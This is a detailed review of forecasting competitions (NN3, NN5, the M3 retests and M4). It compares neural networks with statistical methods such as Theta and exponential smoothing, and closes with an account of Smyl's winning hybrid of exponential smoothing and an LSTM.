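The team first tried groups of echo state networks on single series and found no advantage over the other methods. Then they noticed that the 111 series fell into six blocks, each covering nearly the same span of time. They bet that the series in a block had related causes, so that one series might help to forecast another. Correlations gave mixed support: some blocks contained closely related series and others didn't. The final procedure had five steps:

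1. The team sorted 108 of the series into the six blocks, which had between 7 and 50 members. They forecast the three leftover series with support vector regression.
2. They split every series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, using the US Census Bureau's X-12-ARIMA program. Multiplying the three parts together gives back the original series.
3. For each part of each block they created 500 random networks, 9,000 in all, and trained each one to forecast every series in its block one month ahead.
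4. They ran the networks further into the future by feeding each forecast back in as if it were the next observation.
5. They multiplied the forecasts of the three parts together and averaged the results over the 500 networks.

Step 3 makes this an early global model, since each network learned from a whole block of series. It shared less between series than later global models do, because each series had its own output weights, fitted by regression to that series alone. The other series contributed only through the reservoir. The network could therefore use a fall in one series to forecast another, but the other series didn't provide extra training examples for each output weight.

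Overfitting remained a danger. In the block of 50 short series, each reservoir had 45 nodes and so 45 output weights per series, but holding out the last 12 months of a 52-month history for checking leaves only 40 for training. The penalty on large weights and the averaging over 500 networks had to prevent the networks from fitting noise.

Although its name suggests pure machine learning, the entry also used a statistical model to prepare the data for the networks. X-12-ARIMA fits an ARIMA model to extend each series at both ends before it estimates the trend and the seasonal pattern.

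Before submitting, the team checked their methods on the last twelve months of the published histories. The table gives the average sMAPE in each block.

| Block | Series | Theta | Damped smoothing | Support vector regression | Echo state networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 23.4% | 27.2% | 26.6% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 15.1% | 17.7% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
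| 4 | 18 | 7.4% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 10.9% | 9.2% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 50 | 19.2% | 18.9% | 17.6% | 17.5% |

The echo state networks had the lowest error in every block. Weighted by the number of series, their average was 14.1%, against 15.9% for Theta. In the competition itself, Theta was slightly ahead. The networks probably did better on these twelve months because the team had tuned them by hand on the same months, with five settings for each of 18 combinations of block and part, or 90 in all. The competition's longer horizon, 18 months instead of 12, may also have contributed to the different result, and so may differences between the two versions of Theta.

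Support vector regression beat damped smoothing in four of the six blocks, which qualifies the report that the other machine-learning methods were no better than exponential smoothing. However, the team used the same months to choose this method's settings too.

It is hard to say how much of the entry's success came from training on blocks, because Ilies and colleagues published no errors for the single-series version. They believed that the networks had found useful connections between series. Later work supports their finding that echo state networks have no great advantage on one series at a time. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) fitted one network to each of 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series from M4. On monthly data the networks had about the same average MASE as ARIMA and TBATS, a version of exponential smoothing for complicated seasonal patterns.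 On quarterly data they had the second-lowest MASE. The hybrid that won M4 was more accurate on both. Häußer gave each network only the previous value as input and did not average hundreds of networks, so his test doesn't cover the full Bremen method.

### NN5

The organisers followed NN3 with NN5, a contest on daily data. It had 111 series of cash machine withdrawals in the UK, each with 735 days of history, and entrants had to forecast the next 56 days. sMAPE was again the error measure. Statistical and hybrid entries could take part, but the main ranking was among computational-intelligence methods, according to *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017).

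Daily data gave a network many more training examples. A window of 24 past days yields 711 examples from one series, compared with 48 from five years of monthly data. But the seasonal patterns were harder to model. Withdrawals depended strongly on the day of the week and moderately on the day of the month, and two years of history show any yearly pattern only twice. Standard Holt-Winters allows one seasonal cycle of fixed length, but these series had more than one, and months vary from 28 to 31 days. About 2.5% of the values were also missing or zero, and entrants had to decide what to put in their place.

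The best computational-intelligence entry came from Andrawis, Atiya and El-Shishiny (2011), in *Forecast combinations of computational intelligence and linear models*, with an sMAPE of 20.4%. The next two entries scored 20.5% and 20.6%, so the order of the top three means little. As the title indicates, the winners averaged the forecasts of several kinds of model. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, list how some of the winners' candidates had done on the last 56 days of the published history:

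| Candidate | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Best multiple regression | 18.94% |
| Combination | 18.95% |
| Simple moving average | 19.55% |
| Better of two neural networks | 19.83% |
| Best Gaussian process (a flexible curve-fitting method) | 19.90% |
| Holt's exponential smoothing | 23.77% |

A linear regression did as well as the combination, and a plain moving average did slightly better than either network. NN5 is therefore weak evidence for neural networks, even though a system that included them won the main ranking. It is also weak evidence against exponential smoothing, because Holt's method extends the latest slope, which is risky over eight weeks of noisy daily data, and the list has no damped version.

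Ben Taieb and colleagues used the NN5 series to test which other choices mattered. They used one learning method throughout, which forecasts from the past episodes most similar to the present, and varied the steps around it. Removing the weekly and monthly patterns before forecasting and restoring them afterwards reduced the error in 38 of 39 comparisons. On the competition's holdout, one version's error fell from 21.57% to 20.18%. The method could in principle have learned these patterns itself, but only along with everything else in the series. Nelson and colleagues had found in 1999 that neural networks also forecast 68 monthly series from the 1982 competition better after seasonal adjustment.

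The long horizon created a second difficulty. When a model forecasts one day ahead and uses its own forecasts as inputs, early errors carry forward. With a 24-day window, all the inputs are forecasts from the 25th day on. Models that produced all 56 values at once avoided this problem. With seasonal adjustment and averaging over several models, their holdout error was about 20.2%, compared with 21.4% for the step-by-step approach.

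Ben Taieb and colleagues chose their preferred version using only the published history, and it scored 20.28% on the holdout, just below the winning 20.4%. But they did this after the competition, and the standard error of their score was about half a percentage point.

All the NN5 series measured the same thing, whereas M3 had series from many sources. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore later used NN5 to test LSTM networks trained on many series together, in the expectation that a network could learn more from similar series.

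## The 2018 retest on 1,045 M3 series and the dispute over short series

NN3 and NN5 had only 111 series each, too few to separate methods whose errors differ by a few tenths of a percentage point. In March 2018, Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos published a comparison of ten machine-learning methods, including LSTM, with eight statistical ones on 1,045 of M3's monthly series. They concluded that the statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon.

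Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos began the retest after reading a 2017 article that reported very accurate neural network forecasts of share prices. They doubted the result because share prices move almost at random. They wrote to one of the article's authors, then the journal's editor, then the other author, but never received the details they needed to repeat it.

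### The earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues

The series came from *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues, 2010), which compared eight machine-learning methods at forecasting one month ahead. It used every monthly M3 series with more than 80 values and held out the last 18 months of each. The multilayer perceptron, the ordinary network with one hidden layer, had the lowest error. Its sMAPE was 8.6% with past values as inputs and 8.3% with moving averages of past values. With month-to-month changes as inputs, its error rose to 17.9%, and the other seven methods also did worse. Ahmed and colleagues suspected that the level of a series carries useful information, for example when high values tend to fall back.

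They included no statistical methods. They called the results of earlier comparisons somewhat mixed but added that "overall neural networks tended more to outperform classical linear techniques". Makridakis and colleagues quoted only the first half of that sentence, about the mixed results.

### How the 2018 test worked

Makridakis and colleagues fitted every model to one series at a time. The perceptron took one to five past values as inputs, and its number of hidden nodes was twice the number of inputs plus one. With five inputs it had 11 hidden nodes and 78 weights, but each series provided only 58 to 103 training examples.

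Choosing a design for each series took too long for the two recurrent networks, so both used three inputs and six hidden units for every series. The simpler network had no nonlinear activation function in any node, which made its forecast a linear function of the three inputs. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what recurrent networks can do. The LSTM had nonlinear activations only in its gates.

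To choose the preprocessing, Makridakis and colleagues tried ten versions on the perceptron. The raw data gave an sMAPE of 9.15%, and removing the seasonal pattern reduced it to 8.16%. Adding a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to a power so that fluctuations stay about the same size as the series grows, reduced it to 7.96%. Removing a linear trend as well increased sMAPE to 8.39% but lowered MASE from 0.56 to 0.55. They considered MASE more reliable, so they used this version for all ten machine-learning methods.

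The researchers chose the preprocessing based on errors on the 18 hidden months, which gave the perceptron a slight unfair advantage. The other nine methods had to use the same preprocessing, which suited the perceptron but may not have suited them.

### One month ahead

In the one-step test, each model forecast the 18 hidden months one at a time, using the true values of the preceding months. The table gives results for 13 of the 18 methods. Computing time is shown as a multiple of the naive method's time. The last column shows the average squared error on the historical data, as a percentage of the squared mean of the series. The results for the statistical methods use the Box-Cox transformation.

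| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time | Error on the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (automatic exponential smoothing) | 7.12% | 0.47 | 36 | 2.30% |
| ARIMA | 7.19% | 0.47 | 47 | 2.59% |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 7.19% | 0.48 | 5 | 2.33% |
| Theta | 7.23% | 0.48 | 6 | 2.36% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25% | 0.49 | 2 | 2.38% |
| Holt | 7.32% | 0.48 | 2 | 2.35% |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17% | 0.53 | 47 | 2.11% |
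| Multilayer perceptron | 8.39% | 0.55 | 83 | 2.11% |
| Naive 2 | 8.58% | 0.56 | 1 | 3.66% |
| Support vector regression | 8.88% | 0.61 | 10 | 2.11% |
| Simple recurrent network | 9.48% | 0.54 | 23 | 1.98% |
| Radial basis function network | 9.57% | 0.71 | 146 | 1.66% |
| LSTM | 11.67% | 0.72 | 49 | 1.84% |

Every statistical method except Naive 2 beat all ten machine-learning methods on both measures. The best of the ten, the Bayesian network, is a perceptron whose training penalises large weights, which makes its forecasts smoother. The LSTM had the highest sMAPE of all 18 methods.

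The last column shows that nine of the ten machine-learning methods fitted the history more closely than any statistical method did. The radial basis function network, whose nodes each respond to inputs near one point, had the closest fit but forecast worse than Naive 2. ARIMA fitted the history less closely than any of the smoothing methods but forecast almost as well as the best of them. The networks evidently forecast poorly because they had learned noise. The ARIMA program guarded against this by choosing its model with an information criterion, whereas the perceptron's training had no comparable safeguard and could run for up to 500 rounds.

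Makridakis and colleagues described ARIMA as the linear form of the perceptron and argued that the networks should have beaten it if they had learned anything. Statisticians had once argued in the same way that ARIMA should beat exponential smoothing, and Makridakis and colleagues rejected that argument in the same paper. A more flexible model can learn real patterns and still forecast less accurately than a simpler one.

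The two groups overlapped in computing time. Theta and the simpler smoothing methods ran very quickly, but ARIMA took about as long as the Bayesian network. The slowest method, a form of local averaging called a generalized regression network, took 389 times as long as the naive method.

### Eighteen months ahead

For longer horizons, Makridakis and colleagues kept only the two best machine-learning methods, so they never tested the LSTM more than one month ahead. They tried three ways of forecasting 18 months ahead: feeding each forecast back in as an input, giving one network 18 outputs, and training 18 separate networks, one for each horizon.

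| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | Months 13–18 | Average sMAPE | Average MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.96% | 13.19% | 10.89% | 0.90 | 2 |
| Comb | 8.95% | 13.38% | 10.97% | 0.91 | 3 |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 8.96% | 13.46% | 11.02% | 0.92 | 2 |
| ETS | 9.07% | 13.74% | 11.26% | 0.92 | 57 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 9.17% | 13.77% | 11.26% | 0.97 | 2 |
| ARIMA | 8.93% | 13.84% | 11.28% | 0.89 | 74 |
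| Bayesian network, fed back | 9.39% | 14.80% | 12.09% | 0.93 | 142 |
| Perceptron, fed back | 9.53% | 15.00% | 12.29% | 0.96 | 246 |
| Perceptron, 18 networks | 9.53% | 16.08% | 12.77% | 1.01 | 4,007 |
| Naive 2 | 10.78% | 15.08% | 12.77% | 1.05 | 1 |
| Perceptron, 18 outputs | 10.72% | 16.20% | 13.49% | 1.08 | 439 |

The Bayesian network's sMAPE was 0.4 percentage points higher than Theta's over the first six months and 1.6 points higher over the last six. The gap is much smaller on MASE. The Bayesian network beat simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method on average, and over the last six months its MASE of 1.20 equalled Comb's and was slightly lower than ETS's. The claim in the paper's abstract that the statistical methods dominate on both measures at all horizons is therefore too strong.

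In NN5, whose series were several times longer than the M3 series, models that forecast the whole horizon at once had done better than models that fed their forecasts back. In the 2018 retest, the perceptron with 18 outputs did worst. In a network with five inputs and 11 hidden nodes, going from one output to 18 raises the number of weights from 78 to 282. It also leaves fewer training examples, because each one needs 18 known values after its inputs.

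### Objections to the test

Readers who discussed the paper by Makridakis and colleagues on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog criticised nearly every choice in it. One pointed out that the statistical methods had been picked for their success in M3 and then tested on M3 data. This can explain only a little of the gap between the statistical and machine-learning methods. Holt's method had done worse in M3 than the neural network Automat ANN, with an sMAPE of 14.6% against 14.1%, yet in the retest it beat all ten machine-learning methods one month ahead. The same reader's complaint about software is harder to dismiss, because the perceptron and the radial basis function network ran on a neural-network simulator whose latest version seemed to date from 1995.

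Several readers also thought the series far too short for machine learning. Makridakis and colleagues had themselves warned that longer series might change the result, because the networks could then set their weights better.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested this explanation in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They reported that the 1,045 series had 66 to 144 observations, with an average of 118. Ahmed and colleagues give a range of 81 to 126 for the same series, including the hidden months. The wider range probably describes all of M3's monthly series, because adding 18 hidden months to the shortest and longest monthly histories in M3 gives 66 and 144. Either range is very short for a flexible model, so the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

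### The learning-curve experiment

Cerqueira and colleagues collected 90 series of at least 1,000 values each, from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each series to 1,000 values. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values of each series and forecast the 19th. They then added the 19th value to the training data, forecast the 20th, and so on to the end of the series. At every step they ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. The resulting learning curve shows how each method's average rank changes as the training data grows.

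The five statistical methods were ARIMA, ETS, Theta, TBATS and a seasonal naive forecast. The five machine-learning methods were a rule-based regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a Gaussian process, a piecewise linear regression, and a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each machine-learning method took the last ten values as inputs. The preprocessing largely followed the 2018 study.

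For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better on average when the training data had at most 144 values, the longest length in the M3 data by the authors' count. With more data, the machine-learning methods ranked better. This pattern held even without the seasonal naive forecast, whose poor results had pulled down the statistical group's average. Over the whole experiment, the rule-based regression had the best average rank, 5.11 among ten methods, and ARIMA came second.

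The result was weaker for forecasts of the next 18 values. The machine-learning methods caught up with the statistical methods as the history grew, but they moved ahead only if the seasonal naive forecast was counted as a statistical method.

| Method | Average rank, 18 steps ahead |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.77 |
| Rule-based regression | 4.95 |
| Penalised linear regression | 4.97 |
| TBATS | 5.11 |
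| Gaussian process | 5.24 |
| ETS | 5.43 |
| Bent-line regression | 5.69 |
| Random forest | 5.74 |
| Theta | 6.12 |
| Seasonal naive | 6.98 |

Cerqueira and colleagues' evidence on length is fairly good because they lengthened the history of the same series, which separated the effect of length from differences between datasets. But they tested no neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether an LSTM would have beaten ARIMA with 1,000 values. They also chose series quite different from M3's. Theta, which had the lowest sMAPE over 18 months in the 2018 study, came ninth of ten in their experiment.

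The grouping of methods is another weakness. Cerqueira and colleagues counted a penalised linear regression on the last ten values, which ranked third over 18 steps, as machine learning, although it is an autoregressive model. They admitted that the split is often artificial but kept it for consistency with the 2018 study. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) reject the division between "machine learning" and "statistical" methods.

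The advice to collect longer series is of little use to a business with monthly data, since 1,000 monthly values take 83 years to accumulate. Such a business can get more training examples only by measuring more often or by training one model on many series.

### Deep networks trained on all the series

In 2022, Makridakis, Spiliotis and four co-authors published a follow-up, *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, in the *Journal of the Operational Research Society*. Critics had accused them of ignoring deep learning, meaning networks with several layers. They replied that no mature software for deep forecasting networks had been publicly available when they ran the first study. For the follow-up, they used Amazon's GluonTS toolkit, and Amazon also supplied computing resources.

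They tested four kinds of network:

- DeepAR, a recurrent network.
- A feed-forward network, similar to the perceptron but with up to three hidden layers.
- A transformer, a design from language processing that learns how much weight to give each earlier value.
- WaveNet, a design for generating audio that combines past values at wider and wider spacings.

All four were global models. Each model's forecast was the median from 50 copies trained from different random starting weights. The median of all 200 networks is called the deep ensemble below. The main statistical benchmark was the median of ARIMA and ETS. The table gives the results on the original 1,045 series, with the two networks from the first study for comparison.

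| Method | sMAPE, month 1 | Months 13–18 | Average sMAPE | Average MASE | Minutes of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.55% | 12.50% | 10.41% | 0.86 | 20,680 |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 7.91% | 13.66% | 10.97% | 0.88 | 78 |
| ETS | 8.24% | 13.72% | 11.17% | 0.90 | 34 |
| DeepAR | 8.05% | 13.60% | 11.25% | 0.93 | 9,064 |
| Transformer | 8.86% | 13.80% | 11.36% | 0.96 | 1,374 |
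| Feed-forward | 10.35% | 13.69% | 11.51% | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| WaveNet | 10.06% | 13.45% | 11.51% | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| ARIMA | 8.02% | 15.36% | 11.98% | 0.91 | 44 |
| Bayesian network (2018) | 7.92% | 14.80% | 12.09% | 0.93 | 47 |
| Perceptron (2018) | 7.98% | 15.00% | 12.29% | 0.96 | 83 |

The deep ensemble was the most accurate method overall, but none of the four kinds of network beat ETS on either average. The ensemble beat the statistical median by 0.56 percentage points of sMAPE, which is less than ARIMA's score changed between the two studies on the same series, from 11.28% to 11.98%. Theta's score in the first study, 10.89%, is better than the score of any single kind of network in the second.

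The ensemble took about two weeks of computing time, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical median. The two weeks exclude about 7,300 hours spent choosing the networks' settings. Around 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computing time.

The deep ensemble's advantage depended on the horizon. It was 8.1% less accurate than the statistical median in the first month, became more accurate in the fourth, and was 8.4% more accurate in the eighteenth. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this was because ARIMA and ETS are fitted to minimise the error one step ahead, while the deep networks were trained to minimise it over the whole horizon. To check, they fitted Holt's method both ways, and the version fitted to all 18 months did worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Exponential smoothing may therefore be able to gain some of the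 networks' advantage at long horizons with almost no extra computation.

### All 3,003 series

The authors then repeated the comparison on the whole of M3. The figures are sMAPE.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 15.29% | 8.79% | 13.07% | 4.32% | 12.27% |
| DeepAR | 15.42% | 9.00% | 13.64% | 4.13% | 12.71% |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 16.49% | 9.50% | 13.83% | 4.37% | 13.04% |
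| Theta | 16.97% | 8.96% | 13.89% | 4.41% | 13.05% |
| ETS | 17.00% | 9.68% | 14.14% | 4.37% | 13.34% |
| Feed-forward | 16.55% | 9.15% | 14.36% | 4.53% | 13.37% |
| Transformer | 16.38% | 9.23% | 14.45% | 4.41% | 13.42% |
| WaveNet | 18.36% | 13.62% | 13.84% | 5.53% | 13.96% |
| Naive 2 | 17.88% | 9.95% | 16.89% | 6.30% | 15.46% |
| Global linear regression | 16.72% | 17.52% | 17.57% | 4.78% | 16.99% |

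The deep ensemble beat the statistical median by 5.9% overall. The paper's abstract lists monthly series and long horizons as the ensemble's strengths. The results support the claim about long horizons, but the gain over the statistical median was larger on yearly data (7.3%) and quarterly data (7.5%) than on monthly data (5.5%). Yearly series are the shortest in M3, so each one provides little data, but a global model can make up for this by learning from 645 of them together.

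DeepAR was the only single kind of network that clearly beat the statistical methods in the table. A recent variant of Theta, also listed in the paper, matched its overall score of 12.71%. The ensemble kept its lead when errors were averaged over forecasts from two successive cut-off dates, scoring 12.60% against 13.50% for the statistical median, so its lead did not depend on one lucky date.

The two studies reached different conclusions on the same data because the follow-up changed many things. Its networks had newer designs, learned from many series instead of one, and were trained to forecast the whole horizon. Their settings came from a long search, and their inputs could include each series' starting date and subject area. Averaging 100 perceptrons had brought negligible gains in the first study, but averaging different kinds of deep network produced most of the follow-up's lead over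 ETS.

The closest comparison is between the first study's perceptron with 18 outputs, which scored 13.49% on the 1,045 series, and the follow-up's feed-forward network, which scored 11.51%. Both produced the whole horizon at once, but the second learned from all the series. It also had more layers and used 50 copies, so the improvement can't be attributed to training on many series alone. Such training was not enough by itself, since the global linear regression in the last row of the table also learned from many series and did worse than Naive 2 on quarterly and monthly data. This was probably because one set of linear weights could not fit so many different seasonal patterns.

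## The M4 competition of 2018

Makridakis ran the M4 competition on new data from 1 January to 31 May 2018, while forecasters were still arguing about the 1,045 M3 series. The organisers wanted to repeat the earlier M competitions with far more series and to include machine-learning methods. According to Agathangelou and colleagues, they drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. The University of Nicosia lists €27,000 in prize money.

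### The data and the rules

The series came at six frequencies. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, give the number of each, the lengths of the histories and the horizons:

| Frequency | Series | Shortest history | Longest history | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 835 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 866 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 2,794 | 18 |
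| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 2,597 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 9,919 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of the total, so they largely decided the overall ranking. The University of Nicosia's breakdown by subject lists 25,121 firm-level series, 24,534 from finance, 19,402 from national economies, 18,798 from industry, 8,708 on population and 3,437 others.

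Entrants knew the frequency and subject of each series, but the organisers published the starting dates only after the competition, according to the M4 Competition's *M4 methods* page. Without dates, entrants could not match up series covering the same months and use one to forecast another, as the Bremen team had done in NN3. A global model could still learn patterns that many series share, such as how long a run of growth usually lasts.

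The organisers ranked the entries by OWA. They also invited 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Of the 248 individuals and teams who signed up, 49 submitted valid forecasts. The organisers added 12 reference methods, including Comb, Theta, ARIMA and two simple neural networks.

### The leading entries

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM network. His OWA was 0.821, against 0.898 for Comb, and his sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's. The table gives the ten best entries and the gains over Comb that Agathangelou and colleagues report.

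| Rank | Entry | OWA | sMAPE | Gain over Comb in OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smyl | 0.821 | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| 2 | Montero-Manso and colleagues (FFORMA) | 0.838 | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Pawlikowski and colleagues | 0.841 | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | Jaganathan and Prakash | 0.842 | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| 5 | Fiorucci and Louzada | 0.843 | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| 6 | Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 0.848 | 11.9% | 5.6% |
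| 7 | Shaub | 0.860 | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| 8 | Legaki and Koutsouri | 0.861 | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| 9 | Doornik, Castle and Hendry | 0.865 | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| 10 | Pedregal and Trapero | 0.869 | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| | Comb | 0.898 | 12.6% | |
| | Naive 2 | 1.000 | 13.6% | |

Smyl's lead over second place, 0.017, is larger than the spread from second to sixth. The order within that group means little. For example, Jaganathan and Prakash, in fourth place, had a slightly lower sMAPE than FFORMA, in second.

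Even Smyl's lead can disappear on a smaller set of series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored the published forecasts on 1,000 monthly series, mostly ones with long histories. FFORMA came first with an OWA of 0.831, Jaganathan and Prakash second with 0.841, and Smyl third with 0.848. The entries' scores on this sample differed from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03, as much as the gaps between entries, so a contest the size of NN3 could not have distinguished between these methods.

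M4 had enough series to average out the chance effects of which ones were selected, but it scored each one from a single cut-off date. Castle and colleagues forecast the yearly series one step ahead from successive dates and found that the ranking of methods could change from one date to the next. Average errors varied between dates about as much in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645, so they thought M4's rankings might be about as uncertain as M3's.

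Smyl and the FFORMA team also produced the best prediction intervals. Forecasting methods usually give intervals that are too narrow, but the 95% intervals of these two entries contained close to 95% of the true values. The organisers knew of no earlier method that had done this.

### Reference methods and pure machine learning

In *Forecasting with sktime*, Löning and Király (2020) reran most of the organisers' reference methods in new software. The last column of the table gives the computing time in the original competition.

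| Method | sMAPE | OWA | Time in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.26% | 0.900 | 13 minutes |
| Comb | 12.67% | 0.914 | 33 minutes |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 12.69% | 0.920 | 15 minutes |
| ARIMA | 12.99% | 0.920 | 51 hours |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 13.09% | 0.970 | 8 minutes |
| Holt | 14.16% | 0.997 | 13 minutes |
| Naive 2 | 13.56% | 1.000 | 3 minutes |
| Recurrent network | 15.12% | 1.067 | 1,081 hours |
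| Feed-forward network | 16.48% | 1.156 | 25 hours |

Löning and Király calculated overall OWA by averaging the OWAs for each frequency, weighted by the number of series. This method differs slightly from the official one and gives Smyl a score of 0.833 instead of 0.821.

In the rerun, the two networks, each fitted to one series at a time, did better than in the competition itself but still worse than Naive 2. The feed-forward network's sMAPE fell by between 5% and 62%, depending on the frequency of the data, and the recurrent network's by between 9% and 33%. On weekly data, *HERMES* (2022) gives the original feed-forward network an sMAPE of 21.3%. The rerun cut this to about 10.1%, still worse than Theta's 9.1%. Löning and Király suspect that the underlying software had improved. The organisers' network scores are therefore a poor guide to what even simple networks could do.

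Outside entrants submitted six pure machine-learning methods. None beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The best of the six was Trotta's convolutional network, a design that applies the same small set of weights at every position along the series. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that only eight of the 49 entrants used machine learning at all. The two besides these six were Smyl and the FFORMA team.

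### Results by frequency

Löning and Király also list OWA at each frequency for the leading entries and for some methods they ran themselves. "Theta with Box-Cox" is Theta applied after the Box-Cox transformation described earlier. Legaki and Koutsouri came eighth with this approach.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
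| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
| Theta with Box-Cox | 0.776 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 1.009 |
| Comb | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.982 | 1.506 |
| Trotta (best pure machine learning) | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.996 | 1.071 | 0.634 |
| Random forest, one per series | 0.967 | 1.014 | 0.994 | 1.015 | 1.078 | 0.493 |

On yearly data, Theta with Box-Cox, a local model with very few parameters, was as accurate as Smyl's hybrid. About three quarters of the hybrid's advantage over it in overall score came from the monthly series. On daily data, the hybrid was less accurate than Naive 2, and no method in the table beat Naive 2 by more than 2%.

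The organisers' description of all six pure entries, "performed poorly", fits Trotta's network less well than the other five. It beat Comb on yearly data and, by a wide margin, on hourly data. It fell behind on quarterly and monthly series, which involve many more forecasts, and its overall OWA was 0.926 against 0.914 for Comb.

The hourly results differ most from the rest. Comb did far worse than Naive 2, probably because Holt's method, one of its three parts, extends the latest slope over 48 hours. Löning and Király's random forest, trained on one series at a time, was significantly better than the statistical methods and not significantly different from Smyl's hybrid or FFORMA. It lost to Comb at every other frequency. The hourly series had at least 700 values each, so these results agree with Cerqueira and colleagues' finding that machine learning needs longer series.

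But an ordinary linear regression on the same inputs scored 0.501, almost the same as the random forest's 0.493. Both methods forecast from a window of at least a full day of past values, so the random forest's flexibility evidently added little. Only 414 series were hourly, so these results had little effect on the final ranking.

### How Smyl's hybrid works

*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes a system in which exponential smoothing tracks the level and seasonality of each series separately, and a network shared by many series forecasts how each series will move from its current level.

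**Smoothing.** For a series with one seasonal cycle of $K$ steps, the smoothing equations are

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1} , \qquad s_{t+K} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t ,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the level and $s_t$ the seasonal factor. These are the Holt-Winters equations with multiplicative seasonality but without the slope, because Smyl left the trend to the network. Every series has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and its own starting seasonal factors, which makes 14 numbers for a monthly series. Yearly series have only a level, and hourly series have two sets of seasonal factors, one for the day and one for the week.

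The program cuts each series into pairs of windows. The input window holds past values, and the target window holds the values that follow, as many as the forecast horizon requires. The program rescales every value by dividing it by the level at the end of the input window and by the seasonal factor for the value's month, then takes the logarithm. If the level is 200 and the December factor is 1.2, a December value of 228 becomes $228/(200 \times 1.2) = 0.95$, whose logarithm is about −0.05. Dividing puts series in the millions and series in the tens on a similar scale, and the logarithm reduces the effect of outliers.

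A common alternative is to scale each whole series to the range 0 to 1. Smyl rejected this because it hides the strength of the trend. A series that grows from 100 to 110 would look almost the same as one that grows from 100 to 200.

**Forecasting.** The rescaled window goes into the LSTM network, along with six inputs that mark the subject of the series. The network produces one output $z_h$ for each step of the horizon, and the program reverses the rescaling:

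$$f_{t+h} = e^{z_h}\,\ell_t\,s_{t+h} .$$

With a level of 200, a network output of 0.05 and a seasonal factor of 0.9, the forecast is $1.051 \times 200 \times 0.9$, or about 189. If the network always produced zero, the forecast would match plain seasonal smoothing without a trend. The network thus supplies the trend, which can be curved and differ from series to series.

The LSTM layers are dilated, which means they can take their memory from several steps back instead of from the previous step. The monthly network had four such layers, with gaps of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Smyl found that ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse and expected networks without memory to do worse still, but he gives no figures.

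The program trains the network's shared weights together with the 14 or so numbers belonging to each series. In each pass through the data, it computes the levels and seasonal factors, rescales the windows, makes forecasts and measures the errors. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by many small adjustments, then changes both the weights and the series' own numbers. The next pass rescales the windows with the new numbers.

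Forecasters usually remove the seasonal pattern before training, as the Bremen team did in NN3. Smyl objected that programs for removing seasonality are not designed to make the later forecast accurate, and that they tend to be least reliable near the end of a series, where accuracy matters most.

Because the network worked with logarithms, its forecasts tended to be too high, so Smyl trained it with a slightly larger penalty for forecasts above the true value than for those below it. He also penalised levels that changed direction sharply from one step to the next. A smooth level leaves the seasonal movement to the seasonal factors and makes the network less likely to fit noise. Smyl thought he might not have won without this second penalty.

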